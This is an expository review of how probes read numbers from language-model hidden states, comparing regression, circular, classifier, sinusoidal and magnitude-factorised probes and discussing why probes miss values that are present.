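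The same reasoning applies to the product, 378. To write the leading 3 of 319, a model needs only a rough product, since subtracting 59 from any number from 359 to 458 gives a result that begins with 3. It doesn't need the final 8 of 378 until it writes the 9. A model could therefore use every digit of the product at different steps without holding the exact number in any one hidden state. Merin's faint signal of an unwritten sum, which appeared just before the last digit of the answer, would fit this pattern.

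For such models, it makes sense to read at the question mark and again after each digit of the answer. The drawback of the later positions is that the digits already written are part of the context, which gives the probe more material from which to reconstruct 378.

### How splitting numbers shapes the code

Tokenization can also influence which code a model learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition, using tokens of up to three digits. Some models added numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens. Others added numbers whose sum was at most 999, so every input and answer was a single token. The researchers then used circular probes to read the last digit from each model's vectors for 0 to 999. The probes were 84% accurate on models trained on the longer sums but only 11% accurate on models trained on the short ones. Chance accuracy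 is 10%.

Fu and colleagues' explanation is that sums spanning several tokens involve modular arithmetic. Take 612,378 + 205,901. The last chunks add up to 1,279, but the model has to write 279 and carry 1 to the next chunk:

last chunk: (378 + 901) mod 1,000 = 279

first chunk: 612 + 205 + 1 = 818

Going from 1,279 to 279 makes the number much smaller but leaves its residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, because all three divide 1,000. A model can therefore compute that the chunk is odd and ends in 9 without first determining whether the sum has passed 1,000. This doesn't work modulo 7, because subtracting 1,000 changes the residue. These models use the same vectors to represent number tokens in the input and to score them in the output, so training encodes the useful residues directly in those vectors.

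The chunks in the example line up because both inputs have six digits. When numbers are chunked from the left, the last chunk may have only one or two digits, and the sum then wraps at 10 or 100, which are also divisible by 2, 5 and 10.

Sums of at most 999 never wrap, so nothing in the task favours residues. The model could add positions on a line or memorise the roughly 500,000 possible problems. Memorisation complicates the comparison because some of these models never learned to add new pairs. With the AdamW optimizer, only one of two training runs eventually solved new problems. The 11% may therefore partly reflect models that had not learned a general method of addition.

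In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues trained models on the same task, six-digit addition, with either three-digit chunks or tokens of up to six digits. Only the model with three-digit chunks learned periodic features and readable residues. This is a fairer comparison, but a tokenizer with single tokens for most six-digit numbers needs hundreds of thousands of them, and each one appears far less often in training.

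Baeumel and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their models that read and wrote each number whole got about 85% of sums right. Circular probes could not read the digits of the answer from these models, but linear classification probes could, so the digits were present without being arranged in circles.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) released fourteen language models with the same architecture and sources of training text but different tokenizers, including those of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. A researcher could use them to isolate the tokenizer's effect in models trained on ordinary text. However, each model was trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens were trained on more text.

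Probes can read the residues of numbers up to 999 in Llama 3, even though each number is a single token, because the model learned its number vectors from ordinary text rather than from short sums.

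## Regression, classification and sinusoidal probes

A probe with the right labels and read position can still fail if it has the wrong kind of output. For a digit code, the choice between regression and classification can determine whether the probe works, even when the hidden state contains no noise.

### Ten digits on a perfect circle

Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates, cos(2πd/10) and sin(2πd/10) for a digit d. The ten digits would lie at equal distances around a perfect circle. A scalar regression probe, meaning one that outputs a single number, can only add multiples of the two coordinates to a constant. The combination with the smallest squared error is

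d̂ = 4.5 − cos(2πd/10) − 3.08 · sin(2πd/10)

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.50 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.88 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 7.12 | 7.74 | 7.12 | 5.50 |

After rounding, the probe gets at most two digits right, even though its R² of 0.63 looks like partial success. Those two could only be 4 and 5, whose readings fall exactly halfway between two integers. The usual rule of rounding halves up gets the 4 right and the 5 wrong.

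The regression projects the circle onto a line, so digits that mirror each other across that line, such as 1 and 3 or 6 and 8, get the same prediction. Squared error adds to the mistakes because it rewards a small average error rather than correct rounding. The formula 5 + 1.7 · sin(2π(d − 5)/10), which is also linear in the two coordinates, gets the digits 3 to 7 right but mistakes each of the other five for one of these.

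Real models also have features with periods of 2 and 5. Adding perfect versions of these to the circle raises the R² to 0.84, but rounding the predictions still gives the correct digit for only four of them (1, 4, 5 and 8).

Logistic regression with ten labels has no such trouble. It can give each label k the weights cos(2πk/10) and sin(2πk/10), and the label's score for digit d is then

cos(2πk/10) · cos(2πd/10) + sin(2πk/10) · sin(2πd/10) = cos(2π(k − d)/10)

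The correct label scores 1 and every other label scores 0.81 or less, so all ten digits are classified correctly. A circular probe also gets all ten right because it reads the digit directly from the angle.

### Leading digits in Gemma 2 2B

This fits what Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, where the regression probe failed on the leading digit while circular, logistic and neural-network probes reached about 92%. Noise or overfitting probably contributed to the failure too. The study used pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000, so the leading digit was never 0 or 1. On a perfect circle without those two digits, scalar regression would get four of the remaining eight right, but the real probe recovered nothing useful at any layer. It had only 560 training examples, far fewer than the hidden state has coordinates.

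The missing digits also hid a flaw in how the researchers trained the circular probe. They converted the angle θ into a reading, 10θ/2π, and penalised the difference between this reading and the label. If the true digit is 0 and the probe reads 9.9, the loss counts an error of 9.9, although the angle is off by only 3.6°. In their data, the reading's jump from 10 back to 0 fell in an empty part of the circle, but it would affect a probe for last digits. Levy and Geva avoided the problem by fitting the cosine and sine instead of the angle, and Fu and colleagues by comparing the projected point with ten fixed directions and choosing the closest.

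Sun and colleagues also tested the probes on word problems that the model solved in writing. In one version, the model had to write each step as an equation, and they trained new probes on these steps. In another, the model wrote freely, and the researchers reused probes trained on plain additions of three- to five-digit numbers. The table shows accuracy on the digit the model was about to write.

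| Probe | Plain additions | Steps written as equations | Free-form steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar regression | Low | Low | 3% |
| Circular | About 92% | About 85% | 66% |
| Logistic regression | About 92% | About 92% | 87% |
| Neural network | About 92% | About 92% | 85% |

The free-form scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the probe's best layer. Even so, the regression probe did worse than random guessing. A likely reason is that its output is unbounded. If the new context shifts the hidden states, all the probe's readings shift too and may fall outside the range of digits, whereas a classifier always outputs one of its labels.

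The circular probe lost more accuracy than logistic regression, perhaps because it uses only two directions in the hidden state, while a classifier with ten labels can use up to nine. A classifier can combine the circle with other features, such as one for odd and even, which would help it tell a 7 from an 8. When all the information lies on one circle, the circular probe has the advantage of needing far fewer weights.

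Scalar regression remains a sensible choice for quantities that grow steadily along one direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) used it on number sequences to read a difference between terms that the model needed for its next prediction, and found the difference readable across the layers. The paper fitted its probes by ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights. Doing this with only 4,500 training examples for 4,096 coordinates risks overfitting. If hidden states were normally distributed, the mean squared error on new examples would be about eleven times that of the best possible linear probe. Ridge regression would reduce this problem.

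### Numbers missing from the training data

Classification has a cost of its own. A plain classifier for whole numbers has separate weights for each number, and it can learn them only from examples of that number. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The gradient for the weights of label k is

∂L/∂wₖ = Σᵢ (P(k | hᵢ) − [yᵢ = k]) · hᵢ

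The square bracket equals 1 if example i has label k and 0 otherwise. If 378 never occurs in the training data, the bracket is always 0 for that label, so every example pushes the score for 378 down. The trained probe will almost never output 378, even when a hidden state clearly encodes it.

A regression probe can output 378 even if that number was not in its training data, but it may be too imprecise to do so reliably. One way to keep a classifier's precision is to train a separate classifier for each digit. These can learn the hundreds digit 3 from 319, the tens digit 7 from 472 and the units digit 8 from 508, and then read 378 without having been trained on it. They also need fewer weights. With 4,096 coordinates, a single classifier for the numbers from 0 to 999 has about 4.1 million weights, while the three classifiers for individual digits have about 123,000 in total. However, the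 reading is correct only if all three digits are correct.

Residue labels work the same way, because a held-out number shares its residue with many training numbers. When Fu and colleagues probed GPT-2 XL on numbers up to 999,999, Cohen's kappa was 99.9 out of 100 for residues modulo 100 and 99.0 for residues modulo 1,000. For both kinds of label, the researcher has to choose a base or a period in advance, and a poor choice can make the probe fail.

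### Label vectors built from waves

Kadlčík and colleagues needed a probe that could identify whole numbers missing from its training data. Each number token has only one vector before the first layer, so holding out a number for testing removed its label from that data. They compared four probes. Here v is the number's vector and m is a candidate number.

| Probe | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
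| Linear | a·v + b | Nearest integer |
| Log-linear | exp(a·v + b) − 1 | Nearest integer |
| Sinusoidal | score(m) = (W_out sₘ) · (W_in v) | Number with the highest score |
| Binary | score(m) = (W_out bₘ) · (W_in v) | Number with the highest score |

In the sinusoidal probe, sₘ is a list of fixed sine and cosine waves evaluated at m. In the binary probe, bₘ is m in binary, which is 101111010 for 378. The matrix W_in reduces the number's vector to 100 dimensions, and W_out maps sₘ or bₘ into the same space. The researchers trained only these two matrices. Because all the labels share them, the probe can build a label vector for 378 using weights learned from other numbers.

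The sinusoidal probe works for much the same reason as the classifier on the circle. Suppose W_in extracts cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) from the vector for n. Multiplying them by the same two waves at m and adding the products gives cos(2π(m − n)/T). With several suitable periods, the sum of these cosines is largest only when m = n. The binary probe's labels are also systematic but don't use waves, so it serves as a check on whether the waves matter.

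The researchers divided the numbers from 0 to 999 into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the others. During training, the sinusoidal and binary probes chose only among the training numbers. Otherwise, the loss would have pushed down the scores of the held-out numbers, as it does in a plain classifier. During testing, the probes chose among all 1,000 numbers. As a control, the researchers confirmed that accuracy was zero on random vectors and on the real vectors in shuffled order.

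The sinusoidal probe consistently beat the other three and was nearly perfect in every model except OLMo 2 32B. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the vectors for these four numbers so that it could read them. Llama's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving the four numbers and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. Four numbers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the probe had found real flaws in the vectors and that the model uses the sinusoidal pattern.

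### Learning the frequencies

The matrix W_out can mix the fixed waves freely, so the resulting label vectors don't have to look like clean waves, which may hurt accuracy on new numbers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues replaced it with one wave per dimension. The probe learns each wave's amplitude aⱼ, frequency fⱼ and phase φⱼ:

score(m) = Σⱼ zⱼ · aⱼ · sin(fⱼ · m + φⱼ), where z = W_in h

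Adding a penalty on the amplitudes, which encourages the probe to switch off unneeded waves, improved accuracy on held-out numbers. The initial frequencies ran from 0 to π/4, corresponding to periods of 8 or more. Training can change the frequencies, but fitting them is difficult because the loss usually has many local minima. The probe may therefore rely on longer waves even when a model has strong features with periods of 2 and 5.

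The researchers tested this probe on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical texts, using different numbers for training and testing. Across the layers of six models, both versions of the sinusoidal probe were over 80% accurate in all but two cases and over 90% accurate in most. They did worst in the first and last layers, where information about the number was spread over many more features. When trained on all layers but one, the learned-frequency version was close to 100% accurate on the remaining layer, unless that was the first or last.

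The probe also worked for calculated values. With prompts such as "The result of 27 × 14 is", it read the correct product with over 80% accuracy and was generally at least as good as earlier types of probe. However, the model is about to write 378 here, so the result doesn't show that the probe could read 378 in the pens problem, where the model needs the product but never writes it.

In a small test, the researchers trained the probe on all but one day of the week and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each day, then did the same for months. In every model, the probe identified every day except Monday and every month except January. When they reversed the lists, so that Sunday and December came first, it failed on those instead. They suspect that the formula handles the value 0 badly. Being at the end of the list can't be the whole reason, because the last item also has only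 one neighbour and the probe identified it correctly.

The sinusoidal probe also has a limited range. If its waves have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, then 378 and 1,378 have identical label vectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoding for feeding numbers into a model. The encoding combines waves with periods from 0.001 to 10¹², a logarithm for size and a marker for the sign. A probe could use label vectors built the same way to distinguish larger numbers and identify negative ones.

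### Splitting off the power of ten

A different approach is necessary for values such as temperatures or prices, which can be fractions and range from thousandths to thousands. Giving every value its own label is impractical. Training with squared error on the raw values mostly improves predictions for large values, because their errors tend to be larger and the gradient from one example in a linear probe, −2(y − ŷ) · h, grows with the size of the error.

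In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar solved this with a magnitude-factorised probe, which predicts the power of ten first and the rest of the number second. They gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue and tried to predict its next number from the last token's hidden states in the final eight layers. The first part of the probe is a classifier for the order of magnitude, m(y) = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋. The second is a regression for the scaled value, y / 10^m(y). For 378, the order is 2 and the scaled value is 3.78. The two losses are

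L_order = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(m(yᵢ) | hᵢ)

L_value = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ / 10^m(yᵢ))²

Here rᵢ is the regression's output for the classifier's most probable order of magnitude. Because of the scaling, 378 and 0.00378 carry the same weight in the second loss. Both parts are small neural networks. Training the classifier before the regression worked better than training them together.

The classifier got the power of ten right more than 90% of the time. Llama 2 writes one digit at a time, so its hidden states must contain information about the number's length before it writes the first digit.

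The researchers compared the full magnitude-factorised probe with an ordinary neural network on values between −1 and 1. When the target was the mean of 100 answers sampled from the model, the mean squared error was 0.0061 for the probe and 0.0092 for the ordinary network. When the target was the model's answer without random sampling, the errors were 0.0150 and 0.0255. An error of 0.0061 means that the probe's estimates were typically off by about 0.08, which is good but not exact.

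Taking the logarithm of the target raised the ordinary network's error for the answer without sampling to 0.0400. Piskorz and colleagues argue that log scaling, like squared error on raw values, favours the largest numbers. That seems doubtful, because a logarithm gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. A more plausible cause is that many of their values were negative or close to zero, where logarithms are undefined or change very quickly.

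The probe's main weakness is that a wrong order changes the reading by a factor of ten. The probe averages over the three most likely orders, weighted by their probabilities, so its output can be inaccurate even when the most likely order is correct. Suppose the classifier gives 90% to order 2 and 10% to order 3, and the scaled value is 3.78 in both cases. The average is 0.9 × 378 + 0.1 × 3,780, or about 718, whereas using only the most likely order would give 378.

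### Choosing a metric

R² for a regression probe and accuracy for a classifier are not comparable. On the perfect circle, a probe with an R² of 0.63 got one or two of the ten digits right. Researchers can compare different types of probe by converting every output to a whole number and counting exact matches on held-out numbers, as Kadlčík and colleagues did.

Accuracy needs a baseline. Merin trained a probe to read the last digit of the largest number in each word problem, and it scored 40.8%, exactly the score for always guessing the most common digit. Correcting for chance doesn't help if the correction assumes that all digits are equally common, which puts chance at 10%. The simple formula for Cohen's kappa that Fu and colleagues used for balanced data would give this probe 34 out of 100. The general formula, which accounts for how often each digit occurs and how often the probe outputs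 it, would give 0.

With a better-designed probe, Merin found that the wrong digits were no closer to the true digit than random guesses would be. Merin takes this as evidence that each digit has a separate code, rather than that the digits are encoded along a direction for size. The result would also be somewhat surprising if the digits lay on a single circle, because noise should then mostly produce neighbouring digits. Separate directions for the ten digits, or a circle combined with other features, would fit the result better.

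R² is more useful for periodic targets than for size. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to output the sine and cosine of a sum for each period, and used R² to find the layers where the waves appear, starting around layer 15. The spread of these targets is fixed, so R² can be converted into a typical error in the angle. An R² of 0.95 corresponds to about 9°. On a circle of ten digits, a reading can be off by up to 18° and still give the right digit, so about 95% of readings would be correct. For a period of 100, the same error is about two and a half numbers.

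It also helps to train the probe on the quantity the researcher wants to know. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a regression probe trained on log₂(a/b) ranked two numbers more accurately than a comparison of separate estimates of their sizes, for every model and every ratio. Yuchi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which number was larger, and it was right for 93.5% to 98.9% of the pairs, depending on the model.

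None of these metrics shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) separate four claims that researchers often infer from one accuracy score: that a probe can read the value, that the hidden states form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this value rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. They tested these claims on two-digit addition and multiplication in three models. Intervening on the shape alone had about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions the probe used, so some of what the probe found affected the output but was not part of the shape.

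| Probe | Target | Loss | Suitable metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar regression | The number or its logarithm | Squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights | Median percentage error and share of readings that round correctly | Can't read digits on a circle and is rarely exact |
| Circular | Position of a digit on a circle | Squared error on cosine and sine | Accuracy for each digit and error in the angle | Uses only two directions |
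| Digit or residue classifier | One of ten digits or T residues | Cross-entropy | Accuracy compared with the most common label, or Cohen's kappa | Depends on the chosen base or period |
| Whole-number classifier | One label for each number | Cross-entropy | Exact matches | Can't name numbers absent from training |
| Sinusoidal | Whole number, with labels built from waves | Cross-entropy | Exact matches on held-out numbers | Assumes a wave-like code and a limited range |
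| Magnitude-factorised | Power of ten and scaled value | Cross-entropy for the first, squared error for the second | Accuracy on the power of ten and error in the scaled value, reported separately | A wrong power of ten changes the reading tenfold |

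## How a probe misses a value that is there

A researcher with an unsuitable probe may fail to find 378 in a model that computes it to solve the pens problem. The researcher may also read the wrong position, such as the question mark when the model holds the product only at the 14. The signal may be too weak for the probe to learn from the available training examples. And a probe that works on bare sums may fail on word problems, because the surrounding text changes the hidden states. All four causes produce the same low score, but each needs a different remedy: a probe for another code, another token, more examples, or training data from the new context.

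### Four codes without noise

To isolate the effect of the code, suppose a hidden state holds a number from 0 to 999 in a single code, without noise. Each probe trains on most of the numbers and then reads the rest. In the table, size regression predicts the number's logarithm in the first row and the number itself in the others. The circular probes and the ten-label classifiers read each decimal digit separately. The sinusoidal probe uses waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000.

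| Code | Size regression | Circular probes | Ten-label classifiers | Sinusoidal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number | Exact | Units digit at chance | Hundreds digit exact, units digit near chance | The same number every time |
| One circle per decimal digit | About 273 for both 178 and 378 | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 | About 314 for 378 | Exact | Exact | Exact |
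| An unrelated vector for each number | Nothing useful | Chance | Chance | Chance |

A regression that predicts a number's size fails on the digit circles because it gets the same reading for 1 and 3 on the hundreds circle, and therefore the same reading for 178 and 378.

The circular probes can read a digit from a wave that stays within 18° of the digit's angle. They can therefore read the tens digit from a wave of period 100, which stays within 16.2°. A wave of period 1,000 strays up to 17.8° from the angle for the hundreds digit, so even slight noise would cause errors for numbers ending in 00 or 99.

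If the hidden state encodes a number only as its logarithm, it has just one coordinate. A circular probe maps that coordinate to points on a straight line, so their angle can't complete even one turn. To read the units digit, the angle would have to complete 100 turns between 0 and 999. The sinusoidal probe's published formula has no constant term, so each candidate's score is a fixed number times the coordinate, and the same candidate always has the highest score. Real hidden states also have components that barely change, which could act as a constant and let the sinusoidal probe roughly track the number's size.

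If each number has an unrelated vector, nothing a probe learns from other numbers helps it read 378. All four probes fail, even though each vector identifies its number and a model could use the vectors through a lookup table. Kadlčík and colleagues created this situation as a control by shuffling the actual number vectors, and the probes scored zero although each number still had its own vector. A failure on held-out numbers therefore cannot rule out an arbitrary code.

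### The units digit on a size line

The ten-label classifier reads digits perfectly from circles, but it can't read the units digit from a size line, however precise the line is. With one coordinate, each label's score is a straight line, and the highest of ten straight lines changes at most nine times. Every label therefore wins on at most one stretch, while the units digits repeat over and over. Each complete run from 0 to 9 within a stretch contributes one correct reading, and each of the nine boundaries adds at most one more. That gives the limit of 10.9% that Fu and colleagues derived:

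(100 + 9) / 1,000 = 10.9%

The argument depends only on the order of the numbers along the line, so it holds whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. The same counting gives limits for the other digits.

| Digit | Runs from 0 to 9 between 0 and 999 | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 | 100% |
| Tens | 10 | 19% |
| Units | 100 | 10.9% |

A classifier can read the hundreds digit well and the units digit at chance whether the model represents the number only roughly or encodes its exact size along a line. Predicting the number's size with a regression and rounding the result distinguishes the two cases. In practice, these predictions have been imprecise, so an exact encoding along a line is unlikely.

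### Accurate sums without readable waves

OLMo 2 32B is the clearest real example of a probe missing information that a model has. The sinusoidal probe from Kadlčík and colleagues did poorly on the model's number vectors, which show little of the usual wave pattern. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

The additions used pairs of numbers from 1 to 499, and there are 249,001 such pairs. If the researchers tested them all, an error rate of 0.05% is about 125 errors. A single number that the model always misread would appear in 997 of these problems, so the model must distinguish practically all the numbers. The token's vector is its only source of information about which number it received, so the vector must contain the information needed to distinguish them.

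The probe failed here either because the model uses a different code or because its wave pattern is too noisy to learn from fewer than 1,000 vectors. The read position and the context can't explain the failure, because the probe read the vectors directly, before the first layer. Kadlčík and colleagues favour a different code, and they acknowledge that their method needs a known structure and doesn't apply to this model. More training data can't show which explanation is right, since a model has only one such vector per number. Probing later layers might help, because the model could convert irregular vectors into a regular code there.

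A failed reading is not always a false negative, though, because the model's own vector for the number may be flawed. Of the four numbers that the sinusoidal probe misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999), only 4 could appear in the additions. Problems with a 4 made up 0.4% of the additions but 4.6% of the model's errors, which suggests that its vector for 4 is flawed. The subtraction results don't suggest a flaw, since problems with 4, 977 or 999 made up about 0.6% of the subtractions and 0.39% of the errors.

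### Misses on correct answers

Correct answers also offer a way to measure how often a probe misses. When Llama 3 answers a multiplication with a single token, it chooses that token using the last layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. If the answer is right, that hidden state must contain the product. Any failure to find it is a false negative, so the miss rate is

miss rate = correct answers where the probe fails / all correct answers

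In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik and colleagues report the necessary figures for Llama 3.2 3B.

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Wrong answers where a probe found the right result | None wrong | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Correct answers where no probe found the result | 1.4% | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

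The two figures for multiplication are both near 26%, but they describe opposite cases. One is the miss rate, 26.1%. A result counts as missed only if the probes on every layer fail to give it, so a researcher who probed only one layer would miss at least as many.

It is not entirely clear from the bottom row's label whether its percentages are shares of the correct answers or of all problems. The division column makes the first reading more plausible, because under the second the probes would have missed the result in every correctly answered division, yet found it in 94.4% of the wrongly answered ones. The choice matters little for multiplication, where the second reading would give a miss rate of 28.9%.

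With a miss rate this high, a failed reading is weak evidence that the model hasn't worked out the product. Out of 1,000 multiplications, the model would get 904 right, and the probes would miss the product in 236 of those. It would get the other 96 wrong, and the probes would find no correct product in 71 of those. So the model would have the right answer in 77% of the 307 cases where the probes failed to find the correct product.

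The cause of the misses is unclear. Štefánik and colleagues observed that the wave pattern was less precise for products than for sums, which would weaken the signal. The "sin probe" in the table's caption may be the older of their two sinusoidal designs, and the newer one may miss less. The miss rate could well be higher for an unwritten value, such as 378 in the pens problem, because the model isn't about to output it.

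### Reading at the wrong token

A probe can be right about one hidden state and still mislead a researcher about the model. In Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers up to four times, Merin trained ordinary probes to read a digit copied from a word problem. The probes read the digit perfectly at its own token. One token later they were right about half the time, and only early in the first pass through the layers. Three or more tokens later, they were at chance. In the pens problem, a probe of this kind might read the 4 of 14 at its own token but fail to read it by the semicolon.

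A probe can also read the wrong position by accident. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained probes to locate the step at which a model's reasoning failed, and no single probe it tested beat a simple rule based on length. It also reports that for about half of the solutions, the position read for the final step belonged to an earlier step. It did not rerun the analysis with corrected positions. The paper rightly concludes only that the hidden states may still contain the information, but "the tested probes do not recover it".

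A simple check is to print the token at each read position and confirm that the probe can read a written number at the number's last token. This would catch most indexing errors, but it wouldn't show where a model stores a computed value.

### Weak signals and small training sets

When the code and position are right, a probe's accuracy still depends on the strength of the signal and the number of training examples. A simple case is a probe that separates odd from even numbers by comparing each hidden state with the average of each group. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all p coordinates and the n training examples divide evenly between the groups. If the distance between the true averages is Δ times the standard deviation of the noise, the accuracy on new examples is about

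accuracy ≈ Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4p/n)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The term 4p/n comes from errors in the estimated averages and shrinks as the training set grows. For 4,096 coordinates and a Δ of 2, the accuracy would be 64% with 560 examples, 77% with 5,000 and 83% with 45,000. The signal itself limits the accuracy to 84%, however large the training set.

Plotting a probe's accuracy against the number of training examples helps diagnose why it fails. If accuracy is still rising, the probe probably needs more examples. If accuracy has levelled off near chance, either the signal is weak compared with everything else in the hidden state, or the probe is designed for the wrong encoding of the number.

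### A digit copied from the question

Merin's main experiment shows how large the gap can be between a value being present and a probe being able to read it. The experiment tested for a digit from the question in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It used two models that repeat their layers (Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B) and two standard ones (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B). From 77 word problems, Merin made sets of ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number, so any difference between the ten hidden states must come from that digit.

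To a first approximation, the hidden state for question q and digit d is the sum of a part for the question and a part for the digit:

h(q, d) ≈ c(q) + e(d)

An ordinary probe has to find e(d) while c(q) changes from one question to the next. For the matched prompts, Merin subtracted the average of the ten hidden states, which removes c(q):

h(q, d) − average over the ten versions ≈ e(d) − average of e

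Both kinds of probe were logistic regressions with ten labels, and Merin tested them on held-out questions. Chance accuracy is 0.10.

| Probe | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 0.92–0.97 | 0.79 on average | 0.88 on average | 0.85 on average |
| Ordinary, small training set | Up to 0.23 | Up to 0.17 | Up to 0.14 | Up to 0.27 |
| Ordinary, 5,249 questions | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
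| Ordinary, 45,249 questions | Not tested | 0.31 | Not tested | 0.52 |

With the small training set, the ordinary probes scored between 0.12 and 0.27 across the four models. The score of 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer tested in that model scored above 0.29. More data helped at first, but the final doubling of the training set raised scores by less than 0.01 on average for test questions from the original collection. It raised them by 0.014 to 0.018 for questions from a second collection, which supplied most of the extra training data. A shortage of examples therefore explains only part of the gap.

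The rest seems to come from a weak signal. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5–7% of the spread between different questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Merin replaced the digit with random words. This changed the hidden state much more, and an ordinary probe identified the word with 0.24 to 0.74 accuracy. So the read position and the type of probe could work when the signal was stronger.

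Merin built another decoder from the average hidden states for each digit and calculated how accurate it would be if new questions varied in the same way as the training questions. The predicted accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.92 in the two smaller models, but the real accuracy was at most 0.21. The new questions evidently shifted the hidden states in directions that the training questions had not covered.

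Merin accepts that using all ten versions of the test question gives the matched-prompt probe an unfair advantage, and describes the method as a test of whether a value is present, not a way to decode a new prompt. In a follow-up, subtracting only one other version still gave accuracies of 0.65 to 0.90, but this requires a second prompt with a known digit.

The result shows more than that changing a token leaves some trace in later hidden states. A probe trained on some questions could read the digit in others, so the trace has a common form. This doesn't show that the model uses the digit at that position. The method also doesn't carry over directly to 378, because a researcher can't change the product without changing 27 or 14, and a probe might then detect the changed input. Merin's tests for computed values deal with this problem.

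### A new context

The ordinary probe that failed on word problems read both numbers in questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?" with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 at the last token. These questions differ only in their numbers, so c(q) is almost constant. A researcher who tested only bare sums could therefore greatly overestimate what the probe can find in ordinary text.

Štefánik and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in Llama 3.2 1B. Sinusoidal probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts worked on similar prompts but failed on natural text. Probes trained on natural text worked on both. The hidden states in natural text clearly contained the numbers, so the first probes failed because their synthetic training data had led them to rely on patterns that didn't carry over.

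Some probes still work when the kind of text changes. Sun and colleagues applied probes trained on plain additions to word problems that Gemma 2 2B solved in writing, one equation per step. The probes still detected with over 80% accuracy whether the model was getting a step right. Their task was easier in one respect, because they always read the token just before the model wrote the digit. There, the model must put the digit in a form that its output layer can use, whatever the surrounding text. It doesn't have to do this for a number that merely appears in a recipe.

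Training a new probe in the new context directly tests whether the change of context made the old probe fail. If the new probe succeeds, the change was the cause. If it also fails, the other three causes remain possible.

### Reporting a failed probe

Because a probe can miss a value in these ways, a report of a null result should name the codes tested, show a positive control at the same position, and give the smallest signal the probe would have found. Naming the codes limits the claim to forms the probe could have read. The positive control checks the position and context, and the smallest signal shows whether the probe and its training data were sensitive enough.

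A positive control is a value that is known to be present. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, gives an example from research on how models refuse harmful requests. The test measured how strongly certain directions in the hidden state overlapped with a set of directions for moral content. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct decides whether to refuse, even held-out moral directions had an overlap of only 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Since the test couldn't detect moral directions at that token, a low score for any other direction would not show that it was unrelated to moral content. Reblitz-Richardson concludes only that the position is invalid for this test.

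For a model that writes 319 as one token, the answer can serve as a control at the last prompt token, because a model that answers correctly must hold it there. Passing this control is not enough, however, because the answer may be much easier to read than 378. The same problem arose with physiological measurements in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), where the positive controls passed but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

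To find the smallest detectable signal, a researcher can add an artificial one to the recorded hidden states. For a digit circle, the altered hidden state would be

h′ = h + α · s · Q · circle(d)

Here d is the digit, circle(d) is its point on the circle, Q places the circle in a plane of the vector space, and s is the typical spread of the hidden states along one direction. The researcher starts with α at zero and increases it, retraining and retesting the probe at each step. The smallest detectable signal is the lowest α at which the probe beats a control with shuffled labels in, say, 80% of repeated runs.

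*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used this approach after finding no effect in a study of neural network training. The analysis detected an added signal reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal already in the data, and the paper makes no claim about anything weaker. The calibration also covers only the kind of signal added, so a test with an artificial digit circle would not show how sensitive a probe is to an arbitrary code.

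A method that rarely gives false alarms can still miss a signal that is there. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes an experiment on image classifiers in which a comparison of probes never reported a signal when there was none, but missed a small implanted signal in all 20 runs, in both settings tested. A different statistical test on the same data found that signal in about half of the runs.

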